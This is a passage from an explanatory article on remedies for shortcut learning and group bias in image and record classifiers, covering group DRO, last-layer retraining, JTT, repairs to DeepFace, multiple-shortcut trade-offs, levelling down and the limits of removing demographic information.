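Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a group that makes up 1% of the pictures has very little influence on the result. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the error of the worst-served group instead. Developers first sort the training pictures by label and attribute together, for example into blond men, blond women and so on. Training then looks for the model θ that achieves

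min over θ of [ max over q of Σ q_g × L_g(θ) ]

Here L_g is the average loss in group g, and the weights q_g are never negative and add up to 1. The inner maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Once the model improves enough on that group that another has a higher loss, the weight moves to the other group.

Sagawa and colleagues tried group DRO on the CelebA hair-colour task, and at first it made no difference. The network had memorised the training pictures, so its loss was close to zero in every group and group DRO had no worst group to prioritise. They then made memorising harder, either by raising the penalty on large weights to a thousand times its usual size or by stopping training early.

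| Training settings | Ordinary training: worst group / average | Group DRO: worst group / average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.1% / 94.8% | 41.1% / 94.7% |
| Strong penalty | 37.8% / 95.8% | 86.7% / 93.5% |
| Early stopping | 25.0% / 94.6% | 88.3% / 91.8% |

Like the penalty against gradient starvation, group DRO reduced errors on blond men without any new photographs, but it also increased errors on other groups. With the strong penalty, the network made about 90 fewer mistakes on the 180 blond men in the test set and about 550 more on everyone else. The network may still have been using gender and only become more likely to label anyone as blond.

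### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is a remedy that takes less computation. As Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, developers train a network in the ordinary way, freeze everything except the last layer, and retrain that layer on a small set of new pictures with equal numbers from each group. In a comparison published in *HSFM*, DFR raised worst-group accuracy on hair colour from 30.6% to 88.3%, about as high as group DRO.

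The result implies that the ordinary network had already learned features that reveal blond hair on men, but that its last layer gave them too little weight. This is further evidence against scarcity as the main cause, since the 1,387 blond men, along with the many blond women, were apparently enough for the network to learn what blond hair looks like. However, the network was pretrained on ImageNet and may have learned some of those features there.

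In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) ran a similar test in reverse. They trained a network with group DRO, and it reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.3% on hair colour. Then they froze its features and trained a new last layer on the original, skewed pictures. Worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, almost the same as the 40.0% for a network trained without group DRO. A probe still recovered gender from the features 92.5% of the time.

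Most of group DRO's benefit therefore seems to have been in the last layer. That protects blond men while the layer stays in place, but companies often adapt an existing network to a new task, and doing so with skewed data could bring the shortcut back. To make the repair last, Deng and colleagues added a penalty on the distance between the average features of women and men with the same hair colour. With a new last layer trained on skewed data, worst-group accuracy then rose to 64.1%, still far below 86.3%, and the probe's accuracy fell to 72.2%.

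### Which remedies need attribute labels

Group DRO requires someone to record the gender of every person in the training pictures. Many developers have no such labels, which are expensive to collect and, for skin colour, also unreliable. Several methods therefore try to find the neglected pictures by looking at the model's mistakes.

Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network briefly, then trains a second one with more weight on the training pictures the first got wrong. Qiu and colleagues apply the same idea to the last layer. They set aside a fifth of the training pictures and weight each one in proportion to e^(−γp), where p is the probability the ordinary network gives the correct label. With γ = 4.4, a picture the network gets completely wrong counts about 80 times as much as one it gets completely right. In the water-bird experiment, the four groups then had 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the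 total weight, even though birds on the wrong background made up only about 5% of the pictures.

The HSFM method also freezes the network and finds the pictures it gets most wrong, this time in the validation set. It then adjusts the stored features of some training pictures until a last layer trained on them does well on those validation pictures. This takes a few minutes on one graphics processor. The table gives results for the hair-colour task. It includes LISA, a method that blends training pictures across groups.

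| Method | Where it uses gender labels | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | nowhere | 30.6% | 95.8% |
| JTT | choosing settings | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| HSFM | choosing settings | 89.2% | 90.6% |
| DFR | retraining the last layer | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Group DRO | all training pictures | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| LISA | all training pictures | 89.3% | 92.4% |

The top four methods are within one percentage point of each other, a difference of fewer than two pictures if blond men are still the worst group. Group DRO also reached 88.3% in 2019, although with a larger training set. The best 2026 method is therefore hardly more accurate than the older ones, but it needs far fewer labels.

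JTT, HSFM and the method of Qiu and colleagues still use gender labels on the validation pictures to choose their settings. Every method needs some outside information, because the training data alone do not show which of two predictive features will remain reliable. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) supplies that information through edits that change a suspected shortcut, such as the background, but leave the label correct. When software could choose from a library of exact edits, the method beat methods that use group labels on two benchmarks. When the software had to generate its own edits, the method beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did less well than with exact edits.

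Delzer and Bender's reproducibility study tested remedies under harder conditions, using small, heavily skewed datasets. They compared group DRO and DFR with three methods that use explanations of a model's decisions. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It edits pictures until the model changes its answer, checks whether the edit changed the intended feature or an irrelevant one, and adds the corrected examples to the training set.

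Delzer and Bender also replaced the true group labels with ones that software inferred by clustering heatmaps. The software performed poorly when features were complex or the rare groups very small, which is when developers would most need it. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, not from the start of training, so their results for that method are not directly comparable with those of Sagawa and colleagues, but are more relevant to a company repairing an existing product.

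### Repairs to face classifiers

Outsiders cannot retrain commercial gender classifiers, so researchers have tried to repair free ones. Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, worked on DeepFace, which had mislabelled about four in five Black women in an earlier audit. They collected photographs of 6,579 cricketers from eight countries and retrained DeepFace on 16 of them, one woman and one man from each country. The table shows results on 480 other cricketers for a version in which half of the 16 pictures had added colour noise. "North" means Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa, and "South" means India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies.

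| | Men, North | Women, North | Men, South | Women, South | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100% | 70% | 100% | 30% | 50 points |
| After | 89.0% | 100% | 94.4% | 86.3% | 1.5 points |

The study's main result is that the gap in DeepFace's accuracy between men and women fell from 50 points to 1.5, but the 1.5 is an average of two larger gaps in opposite directions. After the repair, DeepFace was 11 points more accurate for women in the North and 8 points more accurate for men in the South.

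A network can learn little about faces from sixteen pictures, so the original DeepFace must already have contained most of the information it needed. Jaiswal and colleagues suggest that the decision boundary moved, so DeepFace now labels many more women, and a few more men, as women. A rough calculation supports this. In the full collection, the original software correctly labelled 99.91% of men from the South. If its scores for women and men follow bell curves of equal width, moving the threshold alone could have given about 90% accuracy for both. The retrained version averaged 90% across the two. A single shift for both regions would also explain why the gap reversed in the North, where the software had needed less correction.

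The repair also worked on other collections. A version retrained on 32 pictures improved from 71.7% to 84.6% on FairFace and from 73.9% to 93.7% on a set of Indian portraits, so it had not just memorised cricketers. But the repair's success is little evidence of what caused the original problem. The boundary could have been in the wrong place because the training set had too many men, or because a shortcut such as hair length made many women's scores look male.

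The researchers also tried contrastive learning, which trains a network to place a face close to a noisy copy of itself and far from a face of the other gender. This raised accuracy for women from the South to 80%, but accuracy for men from the North fell to 82.5%, and gaps of 6 and 10 points remained within the regions.

### Shortcuts that replace one another

Most researchers who test remedies assume that the data contain a single shortcut. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts, for *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022). The task is to tell city cars from country cars. The background matches the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. A nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matches it in 95%. The two cues vary independently, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of the pictures.

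Worst-group accuracy covers only the group on which a model does worst, which is usually tiny. Li and colleagues therefore measured how much accuracy dropped when only the background was misleading, and when only an accompanying object was. Many existing remedies, including methods designed specifically to combat shortcuts, reduced one drop but increased the other.

Alavi explains how this can happen, using a simplified model in which each cue adds to or subtracts from a total score. A cue that agrees with the label in a proportion p of training examples has a strength of log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose a gender classifier uses three cues. Jaw shape is right for 85% of people (strength 1.73), hair length for 80% (1.39) and make-up for 90% (2.20). The table shows the total score for women with feminine jaws, where a positive score gives the correct answer.

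| | All cues used | Hair removed | Make-up removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long hair, make-up | +5.32 | +3.93 | +3.12 |
| Long hair, no make-up | +0.92 | −0.46 | +3.12 |
| Short hair, make-up | +2.55 | +3.93 | +0.35 |
| Short hair, no make-up | −1.85 | −0.46 | +0.35 |

At first the classifier misclassifies only women with short hair and no make-up. Removing its reliance on hair does not help them, and the classifier now also misclassifies women with long hair and no make-up, because their hair no longer offsets the lack of make-up. The classifier relies on make-up exactly as much as before, so in this model removing one shortcut does not strengthen the other.

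Alavi proves that, in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, although accuracy can fall for individual groups. Removing only make-up, the stronger shortcut, is enough to classify all four kinds of women correctly, because jaw shape then outweighs hair. Experiments with deep networks showed the predicted pattern of gains and losses, though real networks do not simply add up cues.

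The same model shows how accurate the edits have to be. Suppose software edits the make-up in every training picture but sometimes also changes the jaw. If hair is still used as a shortcut, the remedy fails when the jaw changes in more than about 7% of the pictures. If the edits cover hair too, the limit rises to 50%. Image generators often change more than they should, so a low limit would be hard to meet.

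Developers must also know which shortcuts to look for. Li and colleagues found that many pictures labelled "carton" in ImageNet carry a Chinese watermark. When they added a similar watermark to all the test pictures, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Researchers had used ImageNet for years without noticing this shortcut. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can push a model towards unknown ones, and that a test for the known ones will not reveal this.

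### Levelling down

A remedy can also close the accuracy gap between groups by making a model worse. Replacing a classifier that is right for 95% of men and 85% of women with one that is right for 84% of each would equalise the error rates but lower accuracy for both.

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues trained CelebA classifiers with a range of published fairness methods, including oversampling, penalties on unequal error rates, and training against a second network trained to detect gender. They compared each method with the same classifier trained without it, averaging the results over 13 face attributes. The methods narrowed the gaps between women and men but lowered accuracy for both, with a larger drop for the group that had been better off.

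Zietlow and colleagues trace the problem to memorising, which also made group DRO fail under standard settings. A large network makes almost no errors on its training pictures, so its error rates there are already equal across groups and a rule requiring equal rates has nothing to correct. The gap between groups appears only on new pictures, because what the network learned generalises better to one group than the other. A method that does not address this can still narrow the gap by adding noise, since a classifier that guesses at random treats all groups equally.

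In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) criticise the goal that remedies are designed to meet. Most fairness measures require equality between groups without specifying how to reach it. When no available model serves the worse-off group better, the most accurate way to satisfy such a measure may be to serve the other group worse.

Zietlow and colleagues helped the worst-off group by blending the codes of similar faces with the same label to generate new training faces. The effect depended on how they defined the groups. The table gives averages over 32 face attributes.

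| Groups | Training pictures | Ordinary: worst group | New faces for everyone | New faces aimed at the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 10,000 | 85.7% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| Gender and label together | 10,000 | 62.2% | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| Gender and label together | 160,000 | 61.7% | 61.8% | 68.1% |

With the full training set, adding varied faces across all groups barely improved accuracy for the worst combination of gender and label. Adding them specifically for that group raised its accuracy by six points, but overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points. The difference between the two approaches is consistent with a shortcut, which extra images weaken only if they break the correlation it relies on. A general shortage of images would not produce this difference, although the targeted faces also gave the network more examples of a rare group.

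In the comparison of women and men, the new faces slightly improved accuracy for the worse-off group but widened the gap in true positive rates from 23.2 to about 25 points. Because that gap alone would make the only method that helped look like a failure, Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging remedies by accuracy for the worst-off group.

### Removing demographic information

Developers can try to remove information about gender or race from a model's internal representation instead of reweighting pictures. The aim is to prevent later layers from using that information. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing it completely can create a new bias.

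Let Z be the representation, A the group and Y the true label. Complete removal means that Z has the same distribution in every group:

p(z | A = a) = p(z) for every group a

The model's answer depends only on Z, which has the same distribution in every group, so the answers must have the same distribution in every group too. A diagnostic model must then report disease at the same rate in every group, which is called demographic parity.

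Suppose that 30% of group A and 10% of group B have a disease, and that the model reports it in a share r of each group. If r is below a group's true rate, the model must miss at least the difference. If r is above the true rate, it must raise at least that many false alarms. The two error rates therefore satisfy

error in A + error in B ≥ |0.30 − r| + |0.10 − r| ≥ 0.20

The two error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, the difference between the base rates, however good the scans or the network are. The choice of r determines only who bears the errors. The table shows the best possible results.

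| Disease reported in each group | Errors in A | Errors in B | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0% | Misses two-thirds of the ill people in A |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | Misses a third of the ill in A; false alarms for 11% of the healthy in B |
| 30% | 0% | 20% | False alarms for 22% of the healthy people in B |

The alternative is to remove group information separately within each class, so that ill people from both groups look alike to the model, and so do healthy people:

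p(z | Y = y, A = a) = p(z | Y = y) for every label y and group a

This leads to equalised odds instead. Because people in group A are more likely to be ill, the model can still predict disease more often in that group, and a probe can still recover some information about group membership.

Removing group information within each class also has drawbacks. Suppose that 30% of group A and 10% of group B are ill, and that in both groups the model detects 80% of ill people and raises false alarms for 10% of healthy people. It reports disease in 31% of A and 17% of B. A positive result is correct 77% of the time in A but only 47% of the time in B, so a doctor should not read it the same way for both. If the disease is usually more severe in one group, making the ill people in both groups look alike to the model may also hide how severe it is.

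Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of removal on five datasets of personal records and two chest X-ray tasks. They made the base rates more unequal by discarding half of the positive cases in one group. The table shows five of the seven tasks, and each cell lists the AUC followed by the gap in error rates between groups.

| Task | Ordinary training | Complete removal | Removal within classes |
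|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | 0.90 / 0.05 | 0.71 / 0.31 | 0.89 / 0.03 |
| Adult (income) | 0.89 / 0.28 | 0.79 / 0.40 | 0.86 / 0.08 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.71 / 0.15 | 0.64 / 0.11 | 0.69 / 0.04 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.84 / 0.10 | 0.83 / 0.05 | 0.83 / 0.02 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.85 / 0.09 | 0.84 / 0.05 | 0.84 / 0.01 |

On the Dutch data, attempting complete removal made the model much less accurate and the gap in error rates six times as large. Removal within classes gave smaller gaps than complete removal in all five tasks shown, with little loss of accuracy. Removal within classes did not narrow the gap on a sixth task, where one group had fewer than 80 records.

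The X-ray results are weaker evidence against complete removal than the paper's argument suggests. On both X-ray tasks, complete removal roughly halved the gap in error rates and lowered the AUC by only 0.01. Parikh and colleagues think removal seems to help when it doesn't fully work. A probe could still recover the group from the X-ray models with an AUC of 0.62 or 0.64, compared with 0.98 before removal. They suggest that ordinary training makes models encode more about the group than a diagnosis needs, and that removing this excess is useful. This would fit the earlier finding that some models for detecting enlarged hearts became fairer, without losing accuracy, when they encoded race less strongly.

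### When the correlation is an accident of data collection

The argument against complete removal holds only if base rates really differ between the groups where the model is used. If the groups differ only because of how the training pictures were collected, the minimum error in use is zero and removal need not increase error.

About half of people are women whatever their skin colour, so a gender classifier loses no accuracy by answering "woman" equally often for light and dark skin. But suppose the photographs that collectors happened to find for a training set include 50% women among lighter-skinned people and only 30% among darker-skinned people. A model could then learn to treat dark skin as evidence that someone is a man. Removing information about skin colour would block this shortcut.

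Removing skin colour completely on the skewed training set would force the model to answer "woman" equally often for two groups with different shares of women. Its error rates for the two groups on the training pictures would add up to at least 20 percentage points, and its answers would become unbalanced once the shares were equal. Developers can avoid this by first balancing the shares of women in the training set, or by removing skin colour separately among women and among men. Parikh and colleagues prove that removal within each class still works when the shares of the classes change, as long as the people within each class look the same as before.

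In CelebA's training set, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. If the model's users differ in the same way, making it label equal shares of women and men as blond would produce error rates for the two groups that add up to at least 22 percentage points. The model should recognise blond hair equally well in both groups, even if it finds it more often in women.
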